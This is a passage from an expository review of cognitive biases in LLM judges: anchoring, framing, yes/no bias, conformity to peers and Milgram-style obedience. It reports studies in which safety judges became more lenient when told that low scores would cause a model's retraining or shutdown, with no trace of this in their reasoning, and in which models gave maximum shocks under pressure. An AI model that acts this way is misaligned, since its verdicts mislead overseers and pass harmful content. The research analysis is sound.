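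$$\beta_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{S}\left[\log P(\text{answer} \mid S + \text{anchor}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid S)\right]$$

He then averaged this value over all 101 possible answers and compared the averages for the high and low anchors. The result often did not match the shift in the estimates. In GPT-Neo 125M, the high anchor raised the estimate in all ten comparisons but had the lower average attribution in eight.

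This can happen because attribution and the estimate measure different things. If a high anchor doubled the probability of every percentage, the average attribution would rise, but the estimate would stay the same. Attribution can show how much the anchor contributes to the probability of particular answers, but not what the model does with the anchor internally, and Valencia-Clavijo doesn't claim otherwise.

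### When an earlier score is evidence

A serious objection to calling all this a bias is that a competent rater's mark is evidence about the quality of an answer, so a judge who ignores it throws information away.

Suppose a judge's own reading suggests a mark of 4.5, with a typical error of 0.5, and an earlier rater with a typical error of 1.0 gave the same answer a 3.0. If their errors are independent and neither tends to mark too high or too low, the best combination weights each mark by one over its squared error. The weights are 4 and 1:

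$$\frac{4 \times 4.5 + 1 \times 3.0}{4 + 1} = 4.2$$

The earlier mark lowers the score by 0.3, a larger shift than six of the eight judges showed, but this judge has made no mistake. If the earlier mark had been 1.0, the best estimate would be 3.8. If the earlier mark had been random and the judge knew this, the right weight to give it would be zero.

Whether the judge should report 4.2 depends on how its score will be used. If someone wants the most accurate mark, 4.2 is better than 4.5. But if they want a second opinion to average with the first, the judge should report 4.5, because otherwise the first rater's view counts twice. Kapetanovic and colleagues applied this second standard, independence, and most of their judges failed to meet it.

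To show that the judges also misused evidence, the researchers would need a different experiment that varies what the judges know about the number's source, since a number from a more reliable source deserves more weight. Psychologists do this when they tell participants that the anchor is random. Mussweiler and colleagues explain that this discourages participants from assuming that the experimenter chose an informative number. If the anchor still affects their answers, the effect is much harder to justify as a sensible inference.

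Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment does not meet this condition, because the judges could not tell that the prior scores were random. The researchers therefore claim only a loss of independence.

Some details still count against a purely rational explanation. The prompt described the answer as a revision, so the prior score presumably belonged to an earlier draft and deserved less weight. On the summarisation task, telling the judge to disregard the metadata did not reduce the overall shift, even though the judge should then have given it no weight.

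Huang and colleagues' questions come closer to the human design, because some of their anchors were obviously irrelevant. For example, they told a model that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked what a pelican weighs. Other questions asked whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor. Eight of the 11 models met the criterion for anchoring less often on the questions with irrelevant anchors than on the "higher or lower" questions. GPT-4o met it on 12.8% of the first kind and 36.7% of the second. The criteria differed between the two kinds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models often give more weight to numbers that look relevant. They may have had good reason to, because the "higher or lower" anchors were between half and twice the true value.

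The compliance data support the objection even more strongly. Without earlier labels, GPT-4.1 correctly judged 48 of the 222 cases the classifier got wrong and 167 of the 219 it got right. That is 48.8% of all 441 cases, compared with 49.7% for the classifier. GPT-4.1 was therefore no more accurate than the classifier, and giving the classifier's labels considerable weight could have been sensible. But the researchers put only wrong labels in the prompts, so following one could only do harm. Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's real labels for all 441 samples, right and wrong, would test whether they improved its accuracy overall.

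## Framing and yes-saying: how the wording of a question moves a verdict

The wording of a question can change a judge's verdict even without an anchor, such as a number or label added to the prompt. A consistent judge should say yes to one of the questions "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" and no to the other. Language models sometimes say yes to both or no to both.

### Four changes that share one name

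Researchers use the word "framing" for at least four different changes to a prompt:

| What changes | One version | Other version | Same information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains or losses in a risky choice | "200 people will be saved" | "400 people will die" | Yes, if 600 people are at risk |
| Positive or negative description of one attribute | "The code passes 90% of its tests" | "The code fails 10% of its tests" | Yes |
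| Affirmative or negated question | "Is this text toxic?" | "Is this text non-toxic?" | Yes, with the answers swapped |
| Added context | "Is this text toxic?" | The same question, plus "If you say yes, we will close the author's account" | No |

Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem tests whether a description changes how much risk someone will accept. LLM judges rarely choose between gambles, but they constantly read descriptions of attributes and answer yes/no questions, so a model's answer to the disease problem may be a poor guide to how it grades.

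When two versions of a question carry the same information, a judge should reach the same verdict on both. This consistency standard doesn't apply when one version adds context, because new information can be a good reason to change the verdict.

Rewording a question can easily add context by accident. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built questions about legal, medical, financial and robotic tasks. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks which office to name. The right answer to "Is this a courts question?" is yes. If the question adds "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently", the benchmark's right answer becomes no, because the closure isn't what makes it a matter for the courts. A model that changes its answer is correct, because the added words change the question even though the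 case is the same. Kim and colleagues therefore score each version against its own right answer.

A single word can also add information. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton gave four models quarrels between Wikipedia editors, each ending in a personal attack, and replaced one editor's name with "Me". When asked whose behaviour was more problematic, the models chose the attacker 66.7% of the time if everyone had a name, 58.5% if the attacker was "Me", and 70.5% if another editor was "Me". Their answers on whether an attack had occurred hardly changed. "Me" identifies the editor who is asking but adds nothing about what anyone did, so the shift is a bias if the criteria cover only behaviour, even though these prompts, unlike the "toxic" and "non-toxic" ones, are not equivalent.

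### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three models to label 1,520 responses safe or unsafe under four prompts. The baseline prompt mentioned no consequences. Each of the other three added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the retraining of the model that wrote the response, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users. This produced 1,520 × 3 × 4 = 18,240 verdicts.

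Some responses were clearly safe and others blatantly harmful. The largest shifts came on a borderline group, such as an account of which household chemicals react with each other that left out the safety advice. These are the results for the borderline responses to requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests:

| Judge | Judged unsafe at baseline | Shift under retraining | Shift under shutdown | Shift under deployment |
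|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38.7% | −6.0 points | −5.3 points | −4.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33.1% | −7.1 points | −2.3 points | −9.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | −6.0 points | −5.3 points | −7.3 points |

Across all the HarmBench responses, 30 of the 36 shifts were toward "safe", three were zero and three were toward "unsafe". Gupta and colleagues also report that 58 of 72 shifts in their wider results were zero or negative, and they put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in a thousand. Their test overstates the evidence because it counts a zero shift as leniency, even where a judge had called no refusals unsafe at baseline and so could not become more lenient. It also treats the shifts as independent, although they share responses and baselines.

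Whether the leniency is a bias depends on what the judge is supposed to do. Suppose it should weigh the costs of its errors. If *p* is the probability that a response is unsafe, *M* the cost of passing an unsafe response and *F* the cost of condemning a safe one, the judge should say "unsafe" when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, a judge should flag a response when the chance that it is unsafe is above 50%. If the threat of shutdown makes a false alarm twice as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 67%, and a response with a 60% chance of being unsafe now passes. A judge that became more lenient under the threat of shutdown could therefore be reasoning well.

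The results for the deployment prompt are evidence against this explanation. If a good score puts a model in front of millions of people, passing an unsafe response does more harm, so the threshold should fall and the judge should become stricter. On HarmBench, nine of the 12 deployment shifts went toward "safe" instead. Shutdown is also a more serious outcome than retraining, yet it moved all three judges less on the borderline responses.

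The experiment does not establish that the mention of consequences caused the leniency, because the baseline prompt had no extra sentence. Adding a neutral sentence, such as a note that the verdicts will be stored in a spreadsheet, would test whether any added text has the same effect. Either way, the verdicts depended on something other than the response and the criteria, which the builder of a safety filter would probably not want.

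DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched that reasoning for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or other stakes, and found none in 4,560 verdicts. A keyword search can miss unusual phrasing, but someone who relied on the judge's explanations would probably not have noticed the shift in its verdicts.

### Why "yes" to both questions has several explanations

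Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement, or answer "yes", whatever its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in surveys of people. One proposed explanation is that people avoid contradicting the authority they imagine behind the questionnaire.

Suppose a judge says yes to "Is this correct?" for 80% of answers and yes to "Is this incorrect?" for 35% of the same answers. If its verdicts were consistent, the two rates would sum to 100%, but they sum to 115%.

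The excess equals the share of answers that got two yeses minus the share that got two noes. An excess of 15 percentage points could mean that 15% of answers got two yeses and none got two noes, in which case the judge contradicted itself on 15% of answers. It could also mean that 35% got two yeses and 20% got two noes, in which case the judge contradicted itself on 55%. Researchers need the paired verdicts, not only the totals, to tell these cases apart.

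Even the paired verdicts would not reveal the cause. All of the following judges produce 80% and 35%:

| What the judge does | How the figures arise |
|---|---|
| Leans toward agreeing with whatever the question proposes | It finds 72.5% of answers correct, and the lean adds 7.5 points to each "yes" share |
| Leans toward the word "yes" | The same |
| Leans toward the option printed first, when both prompts end "Answer yes or no" | The same |
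| Reads "incorrect" as "correct" a quarter of the time | It finds 80% correct, so its "yes" share on the negated question is ¾ × 20% + ¼ × 80% = 35% |
| Calls an answer with a small error both correct overall and incorrect in part | It finds 65% flawless, 15% slightly flawed and 20% wrong |

Only the judge that leans toward agreeing is acquiescent in the usual sense, and the one that recognises small errors may not be inconsistent. The cause also affects the estimate of how many answers the judge finds correct. If the judge leans toward "yes", the estimate should be the midpoint, 72.5%, but if it sometimes misreads the negation, the estimate should be 80%.

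### Fourteen judges and two wordings

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 models affirmative and negated versions of the same evaluation question. The models judged whether an answer was truthful, whether a text was toxic, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a response gave real help toward a prohibited goal. The first three tasks had 1,000 items each and the last had 300.

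Inconsistency here is the share of items on which a judge's two verdicts contradict each other, averaged over the tasks. The acquiescence score is based on the share of "yes" answers across both wordings. It appears to be that share minus 50 percentage points, so a judge that answered "yes" 80% of the time to one wording and 35% to the other would score +7.5.

| Judge | Average inconsistency | Acquiescence score |
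|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 59.5% | −18.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.0% | +2.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −1.4 points |

No judge was fully consistent. GPT-5-mini came closest, contradicting itself 5.7% of the time on average. Two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B, contradicted themselves by giving the same word to both questions more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. On grammar, Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on 91.6% of sentences.

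That model's acquiescence score was still almost zero. A judge that ignored the negation entirely would contradict itself on every item, but if half the items had the property, it would say "yes" half the time and score zero. A lean toward "yes" on some tasks could also cancel out a lean toward "no" on others. A low acquiescence score is therefore reassuring only if inconsistency is also low.

All four Llama models leaned toward "yes", and all four OpenAI models leaned toward "no". Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign that each family has its own tendency, which could come from tuning or other design choices. But the OpenAI scores are all within 1.4 points of zero, and models from the same family are not independent evidence. The Qwen models were split between "yes" and "no".

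After adjusting for each judge's general tendency, Hwang and colleagues found more "yes" answers on the grammar and toxicity tasks and more "no" answers on the truthfulness and prohibited-help tasks. Their experiment changed the polarity of the question but did not separately vary the answer words or their order, so it cannot distinguish acquiescence from a preference for a word or a position.

### When the two wordings are not mirror images

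A careless comparison can make a consistent judge look inconsistent. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine judges under different wordings of the same instruction in the first version of its benchmark. Four of the five prompts about factual accuracy asked whether the response was accurate. The fifth asked "Does this response contain factual errors?", so "yes" meant the opposite. All nine judges gave matching answers on only about 63% of pairs.

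Five prompts make ten pairs, and four of those include the reversed prompt. If the ten pairs are equally common, a perfectly consistent judge will give matching words only 60% of the time. Bellibatlu first obtained this score, before dropping six pairs that a checking model had rejected as not equivalent. Agreement rose to about 90% or more once the scoring allowed for the reversal, so most of the apparent inconsistency had been correct behaviour.

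A later version of the benchmark, with 25 judges, corrected this fault and also measured how often a judge gave different verdicts when it received the same prompt twice. Beyond that baseline, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points for ratings of a summary's coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for preferences between answers and 3.4 for relevance. Rewording therefore changes some verdicts even without a negation. The effect was largest for coherence, which the judges rated from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between two answers. Bellibatlu cautions that judges may apply slightly different thresholds under different phrasings, so some of the lost agreement may not be error.

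Moral questions raise a further difficulty, because "should" and "should not" are not exact opposites. Someone who thinks an action is optional can reject both "They should do it" and "They should not do it". In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models such statements about 14 dilemmas. They counted both agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the action. Among four small models, support rose from 24% to 77% when the wording changed from "should" to "should not".

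People read 198 of the responses and found only one that called the action permissible, so the models don't seem to have thought the actions optional, a view that could have made their answers coherent. The readings also showed that the agree/disagree format exaggerated the models' endorsement by 38%, because it didn't let them hedge or abstain. The models' judgments were still unstable, but less so than the binary answers suggested.

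### Separating the word, the position and the verdict

Haonan Huang (2026) designed the experiment in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* to separate causes that can't be distinguished by flipping a single question. It tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with different amounts of reasoning, in 23 configurations. The models judged 20 moral dilemmas in which one option did the most good overall and the other followed a moral rule. The experiment took about 1.35 million calls, but the main results use 18 dilemmas, and the confidence intervals are computed with the dilemma as the independent unit.

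Huang first measured each model's preference without yes/no questions, by having it rate both courses of action on numerical scales under 24 conditions. The ratings gave a preference from −1 to 1 for each dilemma. Logically equivalent ratings largely agreed, so these preferences could serve as a reference point for the binary answers.

The models then answered whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Some prompts printed "yes" first and others printed "no" first. Suppose the judge with the 15-point excess had seen "yes" first, and that its excess fell to 5 points when "no" came first. Half the difference is due to position and the average is due to the word:

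$$\text{position} = \frac{15 - 5}{2} = 5 \qquad \text{word} = \frac{15 + 5}{2} = 10$$

The 10-point word effect could reflect a preference for the word "yes" or a preference for affirming what was asked, in any wording. Huang separated these two explanations by replacing "yes" and "no" with labels such as A and B, and varying which label meant the affirmative verdict and which came first. Any remaining preference for the affirmative verdict, which Huang calls verdict attachment, comes closest to acquiescence.

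In the results, 1 is the largest possible pull, so the 15-point excess would be 0.15. Negative values mean a pull toward "no", the option printed last, or the negative verdict. The total is the sum of the position and word effects, apart from rounding.

| Configuration | Total yes/no effect | Position | Word | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
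| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reasoning off | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 had no clear preference for the negative verdict when the answers did not use the words "yes" and "no", although it appeared extremely biased toward "no" when they did. With those words removed, Luna had the strongest preference for affirming of any configuration, even though it appeared nearly unbiased on the yes/no questions. If that preference also operates when the answers are "yes" and "no", a bias toward the word "no" may be cancelling it out. Luna's preference stayed between 0.16 and 0.42 with other labels and at every level of reasoning.

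Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices. They argue that earlier conclusions about the models' morality are invalid because the presentation of the options confounded them.

More reasoning helped unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's total effect 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's total effect stayed around −0.08, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then to 0.22. Someone who only flipped the question would have missed both Luna's original bias and its improvement.

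How much any pull matters depends on how close the decision is. Huang modelled the probability that a model endorses a course of action as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

Here θ is the model's preference, *m* is the strength of the pull, and *s* is how gradually the model moves from rejection to endorsement. The sign is plus when the form of the question favours endorsement and minus when it favours rejection. Suppose *m* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.2. If the model has no preference (θ = 0), it endorses the action 62% of the time when the form favours endorsement and 38% when it favours rejection. If it has a strong preference (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 97%.

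A test of obvious cases can therefore make a susceptible model look robust. Gemini 3 Flash seemed almost unaffected by wording, but only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it. As with anchoring, wording is most likely to change an LLM judge's verdict on answers near the pass mark.

Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had other models, acting as judges, record which course of action each had chosen. Two judges from different model families agreed on 99.3% of the records, and the recorded choices broadly matched the earlier ratings. This suggests that the models usually had a fairly stable preference that the yes/no format distorted. But the dilemmas were few and familiar, and had no marking scheme, so the effects may be larger or smaller in grading.

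### Where models lean toward "no"

Language models can show stronger versions of human biases, as well as biases that people don't show. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. In further experiments, most models also leaned toward answering "no", which people did not, so the models' advice changed with the wording of the question. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as an exception among the models.

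A single question cannot separate omission bias from a lean toward "no". Suppose an adviser says yes to "Should I report my colleague?" in 20% of cases and no to "Should I keep quiet?" in 60%. Both answers recommend reporting, so the adviser recommends it 40% of the time on average, which suggests a mild preference for inaction. The lean toward "no" is 20 points, half the difference between the two figures. If the adviser were asked only the first question, it would seem far more opposed to action than it is.

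Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models again in more everyday situations. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* notes that the human participants showed neither bias in those situations. The models therefore had no human yes-saying to copy or reverse there.

Braun's experiment is closer to the usual test of acquiescence in surveys, which compares a neutral question with a yes/no version. He asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording each question in five ways. For example, the neutral wording asked whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". The other four asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, whether it didn't agree, and whether it disagreed.

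In English, all five models accepted "valid" less often when the question proposed it, the opposite of acquiescence. When a yes/no question replaced the neutral one, the number of answers equivalent to the second option rose by between 31% and 203%. Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

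The "disagree" form does not support that conclusion. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to this form with the number of times the models chose the second option in the neutral form. But "no, I don't disagree" means the first option. The "agree" and "disagree" forms can instead be compared directly, since a consistent model should say yes to exactly one of them for each of the 3,394 English questions:

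| Model | "Yes" to the "agree" form | "Yes" to the "disagree" form | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | +26 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | +20 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | +28 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | +30 points |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | −2 points |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o is almost balanced. So the same data suggest opposite conclusions, depending on the comparison. One possible reason is that the neutral form always listed the first option first. A preference for that position would have inflated the first option's share, and every other form would then seem to move the models away from that option. Braun didn't reverse the order, so his experiment can't test this.

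These results make "acquiescence" a risky label for what the models do, because the word implies that agreement causes their answers. A model may say "yes" to both questions without agreeing, or "no" to both without resisting suggestion. "Yes–no bias" describes the excess of one answer without assuming a cause. "Acquiescence" is justified only when a model still prefers to affirm after researchers have varied the answer words, their order and the polarity of the question.

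The same bias can also make a judge look lenient in one company's safety filter and strict in another's. If the judge leans toward "no", it will let more text through when the filter asks "Is this harmful?" and block more when it asks "Is this safe?".

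## Authority and conformity: deferring to experts and majorities

A prompt can also contain other people's opinions. An LLM judge may read that a professor admired the essay, or that six other judges preferred answer B. The judge shows an authority effect if it gives the essay a higher mark because of the professor's praise, and conformity if it moves toward B because of the other judges. Opinions are harder to dismiss as irrelevant than a number from a wheel of fortune, because other people are often right.

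### Two reasons to agree with a group

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated two reasons for going along with others. One is informational influence, where a person treats other people's answers as evidence. If everyone at the table says the milk is off, it probably is. The other is normative influence, where a person wants to meet other people's expectations, perhaps to be liked or avoid ridicule, and may say something they don't believe. Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's line task and found that students made fewer errors when they answered anonymously than when they sat face to face with the group. The group's answers were equally informative either way, so the difference points to normative influence.

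Asch chose an obvious question for a similar reason. In earlier experiments by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary and the movement was an illusion, so nobody had a good estimate and it made sense to rely on other people's. Asch wanted a question his students could answer just by looking, so they would have little need for the group's information.

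This doesn't completely rule out informational influence. If people judge such lines correctly 99% of the time, a student who disagrees with even one other person has as much reason to doubt their own eyes as the other person's. Some of Asch's students told him afterwards that they had thought the majority was right.

A version of Asch's experiment for language models has to keep the features that made his result informative. The model must reliably give the right answer when it answers alone, which a single correct answer doesn't establish. The group must answer first and agree on the same wrong answer. The control prompt also needs a similar amount of conversation, because conversation can change a model's answers by itself. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, gave eight models tests from Malberg and colleagues' set, including the one for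 the bandwagon effect. Putting a neutral user message before the question increased the average size of the bias scores in seven of the eight models. Replacing it with a message that expressed a bias lowered that average in most models, and the bandwagon effect was one of the two biases that fell most. Comparing a biased conversation with no conversation would have mixed these two opposing effects.

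### How much another opinion should count

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far to defer. Suppose exactly one of two answers, A and B, is correct, and a judge is 70% sure of A. A source that is right 80% of the time then says B. The source is independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If A is correct, the source had a 20% chance of saying B, and if B is correct, it had an 80% chance:

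$$P(A \mid \text{source says B}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

The judge should now give B a 63% chance of being right, so switching is justified. A judge who started out 90% sure of A should drop to 69% and keep the original answer. With two options and a source like this one, a judge should switch only if the source's reliability is higher than the judge's initial confidence.

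A majority deserves more weight only to the extent that its members answered independently. If each source is right 80% of the time, each independent source that says B multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.8/0.2, or 4. A source that copied the first one adds no evidence. A later source that copies the first source's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently will repeat B with probability 0.9 when B is correct and 0.6 when A is correct, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

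| What the judge hears | How sure of A the judge should be |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| One source says B | 37% |
| Six sources say B, and five copied the first | 37% |
| Six sources say B, and five each had a 50% chance of copying the first | 7% |
| Six independent sources say B | Less than 0.1% |

If each member of a panel of LLM judges reads the earlier votes before voting, a unanimous verdict may contain little more information than the first vote. Judges that never see each other's votes can still make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar text.

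An expert who speaks outside their field is a harder case. Suppose the 80% source is a heart surgeon, the question is about tax, and the surgeon is right about tax only 55% of the time. The judge's confidence in A should then fall from 70% to 66%, not to the 37% that would be right if the surgeon were 80% accurate on tax. A researcher could test this by pairing a surgeon and a tax adviser with questions from both fields. A judge that treats opinions as evidence should give each expert more weight in the expert's own field. If the surgeon's opinion moves the judge as far on tax questions as on heart questions, the judge is responding to the surgeon's title. If the marking scheme gives endorsements no role, even the shift from 70% to 66% breaks the judge's instructions.

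### The same text by a different author

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, the preprint of an article in *Science Advances*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the stated author of otherwise identical texts. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, labour rights and Taiwan's sovereignty, 4,800 in total.

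Each model then rated its agreement with every statement from 0 to 1 under ten conditions. One prompt named no author. The others attributed the text to a person, to a person from France, China or the US, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models, with its country named. This produced 192,000 ratings.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. It fell in all four models when the text was attributed to "a person from China", and fell most in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, by an average of 6.18 percentage points. The drops were much larger on the three topics in politics and international relations, at 24.43 points for DeepSeek, 14.22 for Grok 2, 4.51 for Mistral (not statistically significant) and 2.64 for o3-mini.

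Those three of the 24 topics account for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall in agreement. Its agreement fell by 23.19 points on the war in Ukraine but rose by 1.17 on the war in Gaza, so the largest fall must have been on Taiwan. Even with thousands of ratings, the results are therefore stronger evidence of how the models treated Chinese authors on these topics than of how they would treat them on others.

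DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to someone from China. DeepSeek's explanation was that a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", because it didn't match the American system.

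Informational influence does not explain these ratings well. If most people from China probably oppose Taiwan's independence, support from a Chinese author is unexpected, which is if anything a reason to take the argument more seriously. In the examples, the models seem to have rated how well the statement fitted its author instead of whether they agreed with it. Germani and Spitale similarly think the models assume that people share their government's position and then judge the text from that position. They also suggest that post-training may have rewarded repeating official views on sensitive subjects, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation.

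In another example, DeepSeek rated a statement about Taiwan at 50% when no author was named and 0% when the prompt falsely named DeepSeek as the author. This resembles a person conforming to their own group's views, but a model would also respond this way if it checked the statement against the expected views of "a LLM from China". The ratings can't distinguish these explanations.

The experiment is strong evidence that naming an author can change a verdict on identical text. The main effect was that the models agreed less, and no prompt mentioned expertise, so the result is not evidence of deference to experts.

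### Six peers who agree

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, studied conformity with BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. They tested 11 models, first alone and then after six peers had answered. The peers answered in four ways:

- Under Correct Guidance, they all gave the right answer.
- Under Wrong Guidance, they all gave the same wrong answer.
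- Under Trust, they gave right answers in earlier rounds and a wrong one in the final round.
- Under Doubt, they gave wrong answers in earlier rounds and the right one in the final round.

For Correct Guidance, the conformity rate is the share of questions the model got wrong alone but right with the peers. For the other three, it is the share the model got right alone but wrong with the peers. The Trust and Doubt figures below are for five earlier rounds.

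| Model | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3% | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

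Qwen2 7B followed the peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. Qwen2 72B adopted the peers' right answers about twice as often as their wrong ones, as one would hope from a judge that uses other opinions but also checks them.

Across the largest models of five families, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, conformity rates averaged 23.5% under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Under Doubt, the peers' final answer is right, so a model that gets the question wrong has rejected the group rather than conformed in the usual sense.

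The other rates may also overstate conformity, because they count every right answer that became wrong, whatever the reason. Llama 3 70B lost 14.7% of its right answers under Wrong Guidance, yet its overall accuracy changed by only 2.2 points, so it must have gained right answers on other questions. It can't have got those from its six peers, who were all wrong. Many of its answers probably changed because of chance or the longer prompt. Asking the questions twice without peers would show how many right answers a model loses anyway. The evidence of conformity is much stronger for Gemma 2 27B, whose accuracy changed by 22.8 points.

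BenchForm is also harder than Asch's task. Weng and colleagues chose hard questions because people conform more on difficult tasks. But a model that answers a hard question correctly when asked alone may have little confidence in its answer, and in that case following six peers can be reasonable.

The best evidence of informational influence comes from comparing the Trust and Wrong Guidance conditions. The peers end with a wrong answer in both, but under Trust they have a record of correct answers. Four of the five large models abandoned correct answers more often under Trust than under Wrong Guidance. GPT-4o's rate rose from 24.4% to 37.9%, while Gemma's fell from 39.7% to 28.4%.

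A source's good record is a reason to defer to it. If every level of reliability is equally likely beforehand, a source that has been right five times out of five has a 6/7 (86%) chance of being right the next time, while one that has been wrong all five times has a 14% chance. Agreement from the second source can be a reason for doubt. On a question with two options, a judge who is 70% sure of A should drop to 28% after that source says A. Some of the errors under Doubt may therefore be sensible inferences, but the models weren't told which earlier answers were right and had to work that out.

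The number of peers who agreed mattered more than the number of earlier rounds. Under Doubt, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six peers formed the majority, but only to about 62% with one earlier round instead of five. Under Trust, the same cut in rounds lowered its rate from 44.4% to 33.9%. When one peer broke with the majority, Qwen2 72B's rate under Trust rose from about 30% to 39.9%, whereas in people a single dissenter usually makes conformity much weaker.

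### Obedience when nobody can be hurt

Milgram's experimenter had four standard prods for participants who hesitated, and he used as many as he needed. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) recounts that the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. Researchers can describe all of this in a prompt, but they can't include a learner who might be hurt.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) used a language model to simulate how 100 participants would behave at each of Milgram's 30 shock levels. Seventy-five continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 men, and disobedience peaked at 300 volts. This tests how well a model predicts people. The model predicted Milgram's results much better than psychology students had, but the results may have been in its training data, whereas the students hadn't seen them. The researchers added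 a different scenario to address that problem.

More recent versions put the model in the teacher's place. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) tests how 11 open-source models behave under sustained pressure from an authority. In Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes an experiment with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The models reached 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs. Afterwards, they rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones.

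Ben-Zion concludes that the models understood that the act was wrong and obeyed anyway. But when a model refused because it was an AI system, the researchers told it to imagine it was human and had it try again, whereas Milgram counted a refusal as disobedience. The moral ratings show that the models could rank the shocks, but not that they treated the learner as real while giving them. The 80 runs also came from only four models.

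The rate at which people obey depends heavily on the procedure, so 79% doesn't show that models are more obedient than people. iefimerida's *Το διάσημο πείραμα του Μίλγκραμ ξανά*, a Greek article based on a BBC feature, reports 70% obedience in a 2009 replication that stopped at a lower voltage and about 90% in a partial replication in Poland in 2015. It also describes studies by Emilie Caspar in which participants give real shocks that are painful but tolerable, so human obedience doesn't depend on the shocks being fake.

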